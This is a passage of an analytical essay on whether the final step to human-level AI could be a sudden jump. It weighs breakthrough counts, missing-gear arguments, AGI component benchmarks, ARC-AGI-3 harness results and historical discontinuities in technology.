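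Forecasters also disagree too much about timelines for their forecasts to show how many breakthroughs remain. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence in 2027, and Ege Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would produce AIs more competent than any human expert.

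An older version of this debate is about whether intelligence has a "secret sauce", a small number of insights that account for most of it. According to the wiki article *Secret sauce for intelligence*, Hanson called the number and lumpiness of the insights needed for general AI his key dispute with Yudkowsky. Hanson thinks most innovation consists of many small gains. He says people who believe AI is different should assemble a dataset of software projects and show that gains in AI are unusually lumpy.

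One argument for the secret sauce is that the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes of information. Only part of that concerns the brain, and much of the genome seems to do nothing. Whatever evolution built into the newborn brain must fit within that limit, and a person learns everything else. This is a good reason to doubt that human-level AI needs an enormous amount of hand-written knowledge, but it gives little reason to expect that only two or three ideas are needed, because even one megabyte could hold thousands of separate design choices.

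The wiki article also explains why a secret sauce wouldn't guarantee a jump in capability. Researchers may find it long before they have enough computing power to run it cheaply, or they may have found it already. They may also need years of tinkering to make it work well.

### Is there a unit for counting breakthroughs?

All of these numbers depend on what counts as one breakthrough, which MTAIR leaves open. It notes that each of Russell's four breakthroughs might correspond to a series of breakthroughs on MTAIR's scale. If each stood for five, his list would move from "few" to "intermediate", and the last step would shrink from a quarter of the distance to a twentieth under the equal-size rule.

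Yudkowsky's unit, the transformer, seems more concrete, and Hassabis may have used it too. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, a third-party summary of an interview, he asked for "one or two more transformer-level breakthroughs". But the transformer itself could be counted as one breakthrough or as the last of several. Researchers had already invented attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of a network's input matter to each other. The 2017 paper showed that a network could rely on attention and drop the step-by-step processing that earlier language systems used.

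Listing the missing abilities doesn't establish how many breakthroughs remain either, because one breakthrough could supply several abilities. Hassabis names at least four missing abilities but expects one or two breakthroughs. Both can be right if, for example, a model that could keep learning would also have a better memory and less need to keep everything in its context window at once. But a single ability could just as easily require several breakthroughs.

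Some innovations also save effort without making anything new possible. Sutskever discusses value functions, which estimate how well an attempt is going before it is finished. Without one, a model that takes thousands of steps to solve a problem learns nothing until it proposes an answer, whereas a value function lets it learn partway through that it has taken a wrong turn. He expects value functions to make training more efficient, but thinks anything they can do can also be done without them, only more slowly. Whether that counts as a breakthrough depends on how much slower the alternative is. If it took a thousand times as much computing power, nobody could afford it, and the more efficient method would in practice create a new ability.

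The end point is also uncertain. Hassabis's definition of AGI includes the creativity of an Einstein or a Mozart and physical skills such as those of an athlete. HLMI is less demanding and requires no athletic ability, so some of the breakthroughs he has in mind might come after it.

### Zero breakthroughs, and the distance that is left

MTAIR's "few" category includes zero breakthroughs, which it describes as the case in which current deep learning reaches HLMI with minor algorithmic improvements and somewhat more computing power. The other cases in the category lead to a large jump, but with zero breakthroughs there is no last breakthrough to cause one. The final jump is therefore largest when exactly one breakthrough remains, because that breakthrough covers the whole remaining distance, and it gets smaller with each additional breakthrough needed.

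In the random-cut calculation, the chance of a large final step depends more on whether any breakthrough is needed than on whether one or two are. If someone took Yudkowsky's range and gave zero, one and two breakthroughs equal chances, the calculation would imply a 50% chance that the final step covers more than half the distance. Hassabis's "one or two", again with equal chances, would imply 75%. Neither man has given such weights.

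MTAIR's rule also attributes the whole distance to breakthroughs, although ordinary improvement covers some of it. Hassabis told Kantrowitz that known techniques still have plenty of room for improvement. In the earlier example, two equal breakthroughs took AI from 20 points to a human level of 100, adding 40 each. If ordinary improvement adds 50 of those points before the last breakthrough arrives, the two breakthroughs add only 15 each, and the last one takes AI from 85 to 100.

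An even more basic problem is that the distance and the number of breakthroughs may not be independent. MTAIR fixes the distance, then divides it by the number. But if future breakthroughs are about as large as past ones, having fewer left means that less distance remains. MTAIR's history of AI includes about thirty breakthroughs. If two more of the same size would reach human-level AI, the field has already come 30/32 of the way, and the last one adds 1/32, or about 3% of the total. If nine remained, the last would add 1/39, which is still about 3%. The number of remaining breakthroughs would then indicate how far away human-level AI is but would have little bearing on the size of the last step.

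A small number of remaining breakthroughs implies a large last jump only if today's systems are far below human level. Sutton's estimate meets this condition. If language models are a quarter of intelligence and two equal breakthroughs supply the rest, the last would add 37.5% of the total. Someone who thought current systems were nine-tenths of the way there could also expect two more equal breakthroughs, but the last would add 5%.

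## Can a small missing piece cause a large jump?

The last step to human-level AI could also bring a large jump in capability when very little work remains. A car without spark plugs doesn't move, however good the rest of the engine is, and fitting them takes a few minutes. If AI similarly lacks one small but essential part (a "missing gear"), the number of remaining breakthroughs matters much less, because that part may be too minor to count as a breakthrough.

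### Whole brain emulation

In whole brain emulation, researchers would scan a human brain in fine detail and simulate it on a computer. They wouldn't program any skills into the simulation, since a working copy would already have the skills of the original. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives a 99% complete emulation as a likely example of a missing gear.

Suppose a team simulating a human brain had mapped every neuron and connection, and knew how each neuron fires, but had the wrong rule for how connections change with experience. The simulated brain might forget everything within moments, or its activity might die out. The correct rule might fit on one page. Once the team found it, the project could soon go from almost no results after years of work to running a human-level mind.

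How well an unfinished emulation works depends on which 1% is missing. People lose brain cells throughout their lives and often recover from small strokes. An emulation missing a random 1% of its neurons might therefore work quite well, but one with the wrong rule at every connection might not work at all.

Emulation is also unusual because nobody needs a half-built emulation. Companies that develop language models release new ones often, and each one has to be useful to customers, which leaves less room for a part without which nothing works. Emulation shows that a missing gear is possible, but it gives little reason to expect one on the path companies are now following. MTAIR suggests that the answer depends on the type of HLMI.

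### A gear, a large insight or a threshold?

Issa Rice's wiki article *Missing gear for intelligence* distinguishes a missing gear from two ideas that are easy to confuse with it.

| Idea | Size of the last piece of work | What leaps |
|---|---|---|
| Large final insight ("secret sauce") | Large | Capability, because the insight itself supplies most of it |
| Missing gear | Small | Capability, because the other parts start to work |
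| Payoff threshold | Any size | Usefulness, even if capability rises smoothly |

In Rice's example of a payoff threshold, an AI with an IQ of 30 is useless for AI research, but one with an IQ of 35 can automate some part of it. A five-point rise in intelligence therefore makes the AI much more useful. The first project to reach 35 might then outgrow its rivals, but that further growth would come from AI improving AI, which is a separate mechanism.

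A payoff threshold could be hard to foresee, because test scores could stay exactly on trend without indicating the coming effect on the economy.

Writers don't always keep these ideas apart. Rice finds Yudkowsky's position ambiguous. Yudkowsky has written that architecture matters most in intelligence and is mostly about deep insights, which suggests a large final idea. But he has also described a project that turns a lead of only seven days into an unbeatable one. If rivals are a week behind, the leader's last discovery can hardly be a huge conceptual advance. Elsewhere he points out that a few simple gears may be 2% of a machine's mass but account for far more than 2% of its performance. His example is children who grow up without human contact, who have normal brains but lack what other people would have taught them.

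Rice also lists an argument from the computer engineer Wei Dai, who reasons that the mathematician John von Neumann's brain must have had nearly the same architecture as a typical professor's and can't have had separate improvements to lots of different modules. Dai therefore speculates that a similar gain in AI might take only a few design tweaks, which a small project could find first through luck or slightly greater talent. But two brains can share an architecture and still differ in thousands of small ways that add up. The typical professor is also at human level already, so Dai's argument is better evidence for a jump beyond human level than for one to it.

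### How one weak part holds back the rest

A formula makes the idea of a missing gear more precise. Suppose that general capability, *C*, depends on ten equally important components. Each has a score *x*, where 1 is human level. They combine as follows:

*C* = (mean of *x*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) measures how well strength in one component can make up for weakness in another. When ρ is 1, the formula gives an ordinary average, so strengths make up for weaknesses completely. As ρ falls, the weakest component counts for more.

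Now suppose nine components are at 1 and the tenth is at 0.1. If ρ = −1, the nine contribute 1 each and the tenth contributes 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. The mean is 19 ÷ 10 = 1.9, so *C* = 1 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.53. Raising the tenth component to 1 brings *C* to 1 for any ρ, but the size of that increase depends greatly on ρ.

| How the components combine | *C* before the repair | *C* after the repair | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
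| They substitute freely (ρ = 1) | 0.91 | 1 | 1.1-fold |
| Geometric mean (ρ approaches 0) | 0.79 | 1 | 1.3-fold |
| ρ = −1 | 0.53 | 1 | 1.9-fold |
| ρ = −5 | 0.16 | 1 | 6.3-fold |
| The weakest component decides | 0.1 | 1 | 10-fold |

Economists have long used models of this kind. The best known is Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Kremer calculated output by multiplying the quality of every task in a production process. If nine tasks are done perfectly and one has a quality of 0.1, output is a tenth of its maximum. Many small flaws can also greatly reduce output. If all ten tasks have a quality of 0.9, output is only about 35% of its maximum.

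The formula also shows why a project with a missing piece could look hopeless until the end. If ρ = −5 and the weak component stays at 0.1, doubling the other nine from 0.5 to 1 raises *C* by only about 0.0001. Developers could therefore spend years successfully improving nine-tenths of the system and see almost no gain in its overall performance.

The order of the work matters too. If the other nine components are at 0.2, repairing the tenth raises *C* from 0.15 to 0.20. If they are at 1, the same repair raises it from 0.16 to 1. An idea that looked unimpressive when first tried might therefore bring a large gain ten years later, once the other components have improved.

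But a small ρ doesn't by itself make progress sudden. If the weak component improves gradually, *C* improves gradually with it. At ρ = −5, raising that component from 0.1 to 0.2 brings *C* to 0.32, and raising it to 0.5 brings *C* to 0.75. For a large jump, the other components must depend heavily on the weak one, and somebody must repair it all at once. Christiano's case against jumps depends largely on a separate question, whether poor early versions of the repair would come first.

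### What if people fill the gap?

AI Impacts argues that developers rarely have to replace a human all at once. New technology usually helps people first, with the person doing whatever the machine can't. Drivers, for example, already use computers to navigate, so self-driving cars won't bring a sudden improvement in navigation.

A person can partly make up for an AI system's weakest component, as when an employee keeps track of a long project and gives a language model the relevant background before each task. In the formula, this help might raise the component from 0.1 to 0.6. At ρ = −5, the person and system together would then have a *C* of 0.86. Automating the person's part would add only 0.14, whereas fixing the same weakness in a system working alone would add 0.84.

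This is a good argument against a sudden leap in economic output, but it matters less for AI's own capability, which would still rise from 0.16 to 1 once the repair was made. The argument also applies only when people can combine their abilities with the AI's. As AI Impacts acknowledges, if a computer is fast but drives unsafely, its speed can't be transferred to a human driver. Each person can also help only a limited number of systems at once. If one person can look after ten AI workers, a system that needs no helper would remove a limit on the number of workers, even if no single worker became much better.

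### What if developers see the threshold coming?

Payoff thresholds are easy to imagine. In an example from AI Impacts, boats might improve steadily for years before one can reach the next island. Competition with human workers might create a similar threshold for AI, since a system slightly worse than a worker could be worth far less than one slightly better.

AI Impacts doubts that human level is a sharp line, because people differ widely in skill and machines will overtake them at different times on different tasks. It also argues more generally that crossing a sharp line need not cause a jump in value for money. Suppose guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets travel at just over 500 metres per second, and today's guns manage 100. Manufacturers know that a gun that fast would sell for a hundred times as much, so they are willing to spend almost a hundred times as much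 to make one. Bullet speed jumps, but value for money does not, because buyers pay far more for the better gun.

Nuclear weapons give AI Impacts' argument some support. They were a huge jump in explosive power per unit of weight, but not obviously in destruction per dollar. AI Impacts calls the argument theoretical and doesn't know how well the evidence supports it.

The argument has three weaknesses when applied to AI. First, it is about value for money, so it does not rule out a jump in technical ability, which is what matters most for safety. Second, it works best if developers know where the threshold is, and Rice asks whether AI Impacts has assumed this. A gun maker can measure a bullet's speed, but nobody knows what score on which test would show that an AI system could run a company. Third, a better gun costs more to build every time, whereas a software idea has to be found only once.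 After that, anyone who has it can apply it at little extra cost, so a high price for the finished system would reflect the owner's market power more than the cost of making it.

Also, extra spending can help find a missing idea only if more researchers and experiments bring the discovery closer. If the idea depends on a rare insight, the field could spend heavily for years and still find it suddenly.

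### Would the first complete system overshoot?

If a system is complete only when its weakest skill reaches human level, it will probably be far above human level in others by then. AI Impacts calls this the argument from uneven skills. For example, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough to drive everywhere, they may be much better than people at noticing bicycles, so bicycle safety could jump when these cars become common.

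Suppose nine components are at three times human level and the tenth is at 0.1. This is only an illustration, because it is hard to say what three times human level would mean for many skills. At ρ = −5, *C* is only 0.16. When the tenth component reaches 1, *C* rises to 1.57, so the first system to reach human level would exceed it in the same step.

The objection about human helpers applies here too, since people can already use most of the machine's strong skills. AI Impacts adds that uneven skills should be common whenever one kind of system replaces another. Such replacements happen often and large discontinuities are rare, so overshooting can't usually cause a large discontinuity. But few replacements involve a machine that is better than its predecessor at almost everything except one skill that the whole job depends on, so the general record may be weak evidence about that case.

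### Do today's systems have one weak part?

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the components separately. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Their ten components, each worth 10 points out of 100, come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists derived from more than a century of test results.

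| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning from recent experience. Test questions include summarizing the ending of a novel the user shared the day before and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. Both models scored zero. Retrieval is a separate component that covers how well a model can use what it learned in training without making things up.

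Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. They warn that their total score can mislead, because a system could score 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, and this "amnesia" would severely limit what it could do.

GPT-5 is not such a system, though, because several of its other nine components were also weak in 2025. It lost 43 points in all, and only ten of them came from memory storage, the one component it lacked entirely. It also lost seven on speed and six each on working memory, retrieval and vision.

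The scores are also old. In August 2026 the official page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. At least one of the other gaps has probably shrunk since GPT-5 was scored. GPT-5 scored zero on adaptation, which means working out unstated rules from feedback, but newer models are much better at games that require it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, applied the formula above to these component scores. GPT-5 scored 58% with the ordinary average (a point higher than the published total), 16% with the geometric mean and 0% at ρ = −1. Fourati then simulated raising memory storage from 0% to 30% of human level, and the stricter measures rose substantially. Applied to the published component scores, that change adds only three points to the ordinary average, but it raises the geometric mean from 15% to 54% and the result at ρ = −1 from almost nothing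 to 49%.

Most of that leap, which looks like the effect of adding a missing piece, comes from how the calculation treats zero. A geometric mean is zero if any component is zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with a positive number, in effect a millionth of human level. If that number were a hundredth of human level instead, GPT-5's geometric mean before the repair would be about 39%, and its result at ρ = −1 would be about 9%. Nobody knows whether GPT-5's effective memory was closer to a hundredth of a person's or a millionth, or what either figure would mean.

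Breaking the components into smaller parts also changes the answer. GPT-5 scored 70% on reasoning despite failing one of the component's five skills, but its score fell to 19% when Fourati combined those skills with a weighted geometric mean. Almost any system will seem to have a crippling weakness if someone divides its abilities finely enough and requires all of them.

The comparison between the two models is more informative, because GPT-5 could do a good deal more than GPT-4 even though both scored zero on memory storage. If the weakest component alone determined overall capability, the gains in mathematics, reasoning and vision would have made no difference. Either strengths can partly make up for weaknesses, or the models had some working substitute for long-term memory that the test didn't count.

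Critics accept that the total hides important gaps. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be called generally intelligent. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that although the ten abilities come from an established theory, the evaluator still chooses the weights, how to treat memory and how to combine the scores. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose Google DeepMind's own list of ten faculties and a testing procedure that produces a "cognitive profile" of strengths and weaknesses. Such a profile would show where the gaps are, but it can't show how much each gap limits the other faculties.

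The size of the jump probably depends on the work. Answering a question about tax law takes no memory of last week, so repairing long-term memory would change little there, whereas managing a building project relies heavily on long-term memory. There may be no single value of ρ for general intelligence, and the same repair could cause a large jump in some occupations and a barely noticeable one in others.

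### Is learning on the job the missing part?

Continual learning is the most popular candidate for a missing piece. Khoja, who also co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, and Hiscott went through GPT-5's weaknesses one at a time in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025). They expected ordinary research and engineering to fix nearly all of them, including vision, speed and invented facts, but thought continual learning needed a breakthrough. They thought this breakthrough would probably be about as large as the one behind OpenAI's first reasoning models, and smaller than the transformer.

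Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident. A model with no long-term memory can't score more than 90%, and a model would need more than half of the memory points to pass 95%. The forecast therefore depends on someone solving a large part of continual learning.

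Memory is one candidate for the missing piece, because training fixes the numbers inside today's models and using a model doesn't change them. The blog post *Continual Learning* describes two workarounds. Developers can put past material into the model's context window, which is the text it reads before it answers, or they can have software look up relevant passages and add them. Once the window is full, some material has to be removed to make room for more. The post gives the example of a home robot that can't remember which plants it watered last week.

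Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such workarounds make systems look more general than they are. Long context windows are expensive, can overload a model's attention, and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. An employee who forgot everything each night would have similar trouble. Notes would help, but the employee would have to read more of them every morning and would never get faster at the job.

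Second Thoughts' *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* is less definite about what is missing. It lists memory, continuous learning, judgement and insight as possibilities, but calls them all debatable, since ChatGPT already has a form of memory. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. If all six are necessary and equally hard, continual learning is just one of several breakthroughs needed, and solving it alone would not produce AGI. The post also claims that language models have made no progress on any of the six. That is hard to reconcile with their gains in planning and reliability since GPT-4, although those gains don't prove that the problems are nearly solved.

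Even people who agree that continual learning is essential may disagree about how suddenly it will arrive. Khoja and Hiscott quote Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying in 2025 that models already learn within their context and that developers might train them to do this better, or even update a model's weights as it reads. He thought many ideas "very close to the ideas we have now" could provide continual learning. If so, memory might improve through longer contexts, better notes and occasional retraining, with no single breakthrough.

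### Two possible situations

The disagreement matters because it leaves two different possibilities open. In the first, researchers already have every important technique, and models become more competent as developers scale up training. They first do the work of an intern, then that of a junior engineer, and then that of a senior researcher. This could happen very quickly, but each model would be only somewhat better than the last. It would also take enormous computing facilities, which governments could see and regulate.

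In the other, today's methods lack at least one necessary technique. Models will keep getting better at many things but won't be able to do open-ended work from beginning to end until somebody finds the technique and adds it. The first complete system will then have the knowledge, speed and working memory of existing models, which exceed human level in many respects. This is the argument from uneven skills applied to language models. Outsiders would have little to monitor, because the decisive event would be an idea in one laboratory.

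The second possibility is more worrying, but it would produce a large jump only under several conditions. The new technique would have to combine easily with existing models, since a completely different design might have to learn everything again. Its first version would have to work well enough to matter. The remaining weaknesses would also have to be small, or they would still limit capability after one was fixed. In the formula, if two components are at 0.1 and ρ is −5, repairing one raises *C* only from 0.14 to 0.16.

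The possibilities also overlap. If ordinary improvement and a new technique are both necessary, which one comes last may be a matter of luck.

### What a better memory did for GPT-6 Astra

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games, are the closest thing to an experiment on a missing memory component. Players get no instructions and must discover the controls, rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with a human. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games also test whether players carry lessons from one level to the next, which ARC Prize calls continual learning. Earlier models in 2026 sometimes solved a level without learning how the game worked.

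Every test of this kind uses a harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, its tools and what it keeps from one step to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two harnesses. The Standard harness works with any company's model and carries forward the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

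| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness affected Astra's score more than changing the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness with maximum effort. The Provider Adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

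OpenAI had already seen a similar effect in its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in better scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the same conclusion.

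A small change to memory can therefore have a very large effect on performance. This makes missing gears more plausible in general, but the results are weak evidence that one is holding back general ability today. OpenAI already used both settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex, so the Standard harness had removed settings that customers already had. Restoring them raised the score without making Astra more capable in ordinary use.

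The restored memory also only has to last for one game. Hendrycks and colleagues' tests require a model to recall things it learned days earlier, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores don't show whether Astra could pass them. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and it stresses that the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a misleading comparison spread at Astra's launch. News reports, including The Next Web's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%. Better memory settings can't explain this still enormous increase. Sol scored only 38.3% with those settings, so it lacked more than memory.

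Astra's scores on broader tests rose much less. The Next Web reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, the same as Sol. Artificial Analysis replaced that version of the index with a harder one the next day, so the tie is limited evidence. But if a missing piece had just completed a general intelligence, Astra should have improved at most kinds of work at once. Instead, it got better at long pieces of knowledge work and worse at some tasks in banking support and scientific programming.

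A more telling experiment would give one model several weeks of real work in the same job, first with lasting memory and then without it. If the model worked well with lasting memory and poorly without it across many occupations, memory would be the missing piece. If the model remembered everything but still planned badly or repeated its mistakes, something else would be missing too.

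## What do past technologies and human evolution suggest?

Tests of current models can't show how large the last step to human-level AI will be, because nobody has taken it yet. Many people therefore look at past changes, asking how often other technologies have jumped ahead of their earlier trends, or how a few million years of evolution turned an ape into a species that does science.

### A search for jumps in technology

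AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) describes a search for jumps in the history of technology. The researchers collected about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, searching for images of abrupt graphs, and offering rewards. According to Discover magazine, a strong historical example could earn between $50 and $500. The researchers then looked for a measurable quantity, such as how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, and enough old records to establish a trend. They never finished examining about fifty of the suggestions.

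The published results cover 38 trends, with jumps measured in years of progress at the earlier rate.

| | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 10 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (out of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

One event can cause jumps in several trends. Just ten events produced all 14 of the robust jumps of a century or more.

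| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
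| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of a bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

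Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a large jump in capability. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. An early nuclear bomb had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. If explosives had kept quadrupling in power every thousand years, they would have taken another 5,600 years to match it. AI Impacts, using fuller data, estimates that the jump was equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate.

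In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Katja Grace of AI Impacts lists several features that might explain this jump. Fission released a kind of energy that no earlier explosive had used, and a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material to work at all. By the time physicists realized that a bomb was possible, it was also already worth a huge effort to build one. This last feature is the closest parallel to a software-limited path, where the missing knowledge also arrives after much of what is needed to use it.

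The two cases differ in funding. The Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before. A new AI idea would enter a field where Alphabet alone is already spending several times as much in a year. The idea might still bring a large jump in capability, but a sudden rise from almost no funding couldn't make that jump larger.

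### Jumps that needed no great idea

Several of the other events are weak evidence about breakthroughs. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel thought a giant ship would be a good idea. Its owners never filled its holds. The size of the jump also depends on the assumed trend. Warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and if the trend is assumed to keep accelerating, the jump shrinks from about 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13.

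The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous record was about one mile. The German army wanted to frighten Parisians and accepted poor accuracy and a small payload to gain range. Grace suggests such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

Transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can turn into a jump. The Wright brothers' first plane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, close to the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the ocean in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But a plane needed a range of some 1,600 miles to compete for the transatlantic speed record. By the time planes had that range, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liner.

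AI could produce the same pattern without a major new idea. An AI system that can't work unsupervised for a month is like a fast plane with too little range. The system's knowledge and speed keep improving, but these gains wouldn't show up in a measure of month-long projects until it could work unsupervised for that long.

Grace points out that someone who tracked the range and speed of missiles separately could have seen the jump in speed coming. An unpowered missile must travel at around 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, far faster than any plane of the 1950s, so the first one to get across was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. But forecasters knew what distance a missile had to cover, and nobody knows how capable AI must be to replace a worker.

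### Which base rate applies?

AI Impacts' results give several base rates, which differ by a factor of ten or more. On average, a trend had about one robust jump of a century or more per thousand years. Such jumps made up 1.4% of new data points but accounted for 14% of all progress.

The last figure is the most relevant to human-level AI. Suppose human level is a point somewhere on a scale of capability. A jump that covers a tenth of the scale has a one-in-ten chance of passing that point, even if no similar jump happens for centuries. A technology is therefore much more likely to pass a given level in an enormous jump than you would expect from how rare such jumps are. Grace puts this chance at around 14%.

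Even 14% may be too high for technology in general. AI Impacts looked for trends likely to contain jumps, and it describes its results as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar trends. Some trends covered only short periods, though, so the researchers may have missed jumps at other times. In 2018 AI Impacts had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years and called the base rate of large ones extremely low. After finding 63 events, Grace concluded that jumps were more common than she had thought, though "still not that common".

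The choice of metric also has a large effect. Sixteen of the trends tracked a desirable feature that isn't the product's main purpose, such as the size of a ship, and these accounted for 73 of the 88 jumps. Six trends came closer to measuring how well a product did its job. AI Impacts counted two jumps of ten years or more among them, neither as large as a hundred years. General capability is more like these measures than like the size of a ship, so this is some evidence against a large jump. But six trends are very few. If a third of all such trends contained a large jump, a random sample of six would still include none of those about 9% of the time.

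Christiano argues that we should expect this difference because large, easy improvements are less likely to remain when many people are already looking for them. Few people before Brunel had any reason to build the largest possible ship, whereas thousands of researchers now compete to build the most capable AI. A large improvement could still come from an idea that is hard to find.

Another difficulty is that the size of a jump, measured in years, depends on how fast the technology was already improving. The tallest structures took seven thousand years to grow from 5 metres to 13, so almost any large building would have been centuries ahead of the trend. AI is improving much faster. Epoch AI's capability index has been rising by 14 points a year, so a ten-year jump would mean a sudden gain of 140 points. A sudden gain of 40 points, or about three years of progress, would be alarming and leave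 developers little time to adapt their safeguards, but it would be too small for AI Impacts to count. The historical record is therefore more reassuring about jumps of a century than about jumps of two or three years, which could still matter.

None of the ten events in the table was an advance in software. AI Impacts examined two AI trends, chess ratings and the error rate in an image-labelling contest, and found no jump of ten years in either. The contest had only two earlier years of results when AlexNet, the neural network that helped start the deep-learning boom, won it in 2012. Two trends are too few to show whether software behaves differently from technologies such as ships and bridges.

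### A faster trend after the jump

A jump may also begin a period of faster progress. Grace found that 15 of the 38 trends had at some point changed their rate of growth fairly sharply, and that in 14 of those 15 a change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconduction rose by 0.41 degrees a year before YBa₂Cu₃O₇ and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards.

Part of this link may come from the method of measurement. If a trend suddenly becomes ten times steeper, the first new record will tend to look like a jump relative to the old trend, even if nothing unusual happened that day. Grace calls her observation a quick one that needs checking. If it holds for AI, progress might not return to its old pace after a large final step.

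### Does a first-of-its-kind product escape the base rate?

Measuring the size of a jump requires an earlier trend, so AI Impacts didn't test any data point that had fewer than two others before it. It also excluded cases in which a quantity rises from zero, such as the number of roller coasters when the first one was built. Any such rise is infinitely large relative to earlier progress, so counting it wouldn't teach us much.

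Because of this exclusion, the base rate for established trends may not apply to human-level AI if it is the first product of a new kind. Its first version might already be very good at something important, a possibility that AI Impacts calls "starting high". The first plane didn't fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide, and nobody had to build a series of tiny planes first.

AI Impacts replies that when a new product is important, people have usually pursued the same goal before by other means. The first transatlantic telegraph was a new kind of machine, but ships had been carrying messages across the ocean for centuries, so the telegraph's speed was a jump in an old trend. Similarly, an AI system that could transform the economy should cause a jump in some older quantity, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. Since jumps in established quantities seem rare, AI Impacts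 thinks important products rarely start at a high level.

The strength of the reply depends on which older quantities people have checked. AI Impacts admits that it may have failed to look properly at very broad measures. Only three trends in its final set approximated overall value, and it found those particularly hard to measure.

Human-level AI is also harder to describe as the first of its kind now than it was in 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky began their debate. No AI system at that time could attempt most kinds of office work. Today's models can, and researchers can compare the next model with several years of earlier scores. A particular ability might still start from zero. GPT-5, for example, scored zero on long-term memory storage, so there is no trend from which to predict how good the first working version would be.

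### Is innovation lumpy?

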